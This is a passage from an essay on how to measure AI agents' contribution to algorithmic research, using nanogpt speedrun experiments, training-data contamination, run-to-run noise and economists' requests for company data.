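The agents' column alone would separate the one-number model from the rest, but distinguishing ideas out of reach from neglected fields also requires the human control. The two apple-picking rows are too similar for any realistic experiment to tell apart. Adding another starting point solves this. People work on the agents' version for a while, and then the old agent runs on the result. If people's discoveries don't create new easy ideas, the agent is still not worth running, but if they do, it becomes useful again, and the size of its gain measures how fast easy ideas appear.

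Existing experiments come close to parts of this design. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) starts agents from 19 successive speedrun records, gives them hints ranging from none to a short paper, and compares their solutions with the next human record. Its starting points contain different amounts of human work, but none was improved to the same level by agents. METR tried starting agents from the 12th record, from November 2024, and had to discard the results because the models had memorized later records. One model's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements". An old starting point makes this contamination more likely, while a recent one already contains agent work. METR lists both as problems to avoid, but changing the starting point to reduce one makes the other worse.

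Recursive's work on the autoresearch task shows how much training-data contamination could matter. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that in one run the system started from a plain, untuned model and improved its score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best of 0.9372. Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts that an agent that starts from an unoptimized algorithm will stall well short of the best human result. Either the system could reach nearly all the improvements the community had found, or it knew the community's methods from its training data, and we can't tell which from the score.

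Two Prime Intellect experiments illustrate the same difficulty. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the step-counting track for two weeks, and both beat the best human result of 2,990 steps. Opus set the record at 2,930. In August, GPT-5.5 started from older code that took 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and only reached 3,234. The two experiments differed in starting point, time allowed, and access to other people's work.

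A cleaner design would have people and agents each improve the same new algorithm, without seeing the other group's work, until both versions performed equally well. At METR's figure of $2,500 per 1% gain, a human version with a 10% gain would cost about $25,000 in labour. Researchers could more cheaply compare Fable 5's recipe at 2,726 steps with the human entry closest to it, but this pair would be less clean because the human contestants may have learned from the agents' earlier records or used AI themselves.

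Noise limits what such a test can detect. Prime Intellect found that two runs with the same model and set-up ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours of agent time, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's total gain of 56 steps. A difference would show clearly only with strong agents and several runs of each.

### What economists want companies to publish

Cunningham and colleagues give a wish list of data that companies could measure and safely publish. The three gaps they consider most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided among its inputs, and how much AI contributes to research, for instance its share of technical advances.

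| Wanted | Available when they wrote |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Estimates of yearly efficiency growth between 3-fold and 10-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Total headcount, growing 2- to 3-fold a year |
| Spending on computing power for AI researchers | Nothing |
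| A randomized trial of what a better model does for researchers' productivity | Self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to 4-fold |
| Returns to spending on people, agents and both together, on real training problems | Benchmarks that differ from real problems |

They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to learn how well one replaces the other. A company could run this experiment more cheaply with AI labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. METR notes that companies released a lot of useful data in the six months before the paper, and OpenAI has since begun to fill one of the gaps. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest use at $23,000. The median is twice the cost of eight hours of labour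 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for a speedrun contributor.

Most of these items would help to estimate r and the strength of the feedback loop, which a one-number model also needs. Even the share of technical advances that AI produces doesn't measure depth, because a hundred adjusted constants could count the same as one new optimizer. To measure depth, companies would have to log who or what found each accepted improvement, its size, the resources used in failed attempts, and an estimate of the hours a skilled person would have needed. Someone should make that estimate before seeing the solution, because a finished idea looks easier than it was. The log would show how gains are distributed across levels of difficulty, and whether agents find more improvements after each deep human discovery.

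Neither the log nor the speedrun can measure b, the gain in reach per idea. Speedrun models are far too small to do research, so a better recipe for training them never produces a better researcher. To measure b, a company would have to train two successors with the same computing power, one with the latest discoveries and one without, and compare how far each can reach on problems neither has seen.
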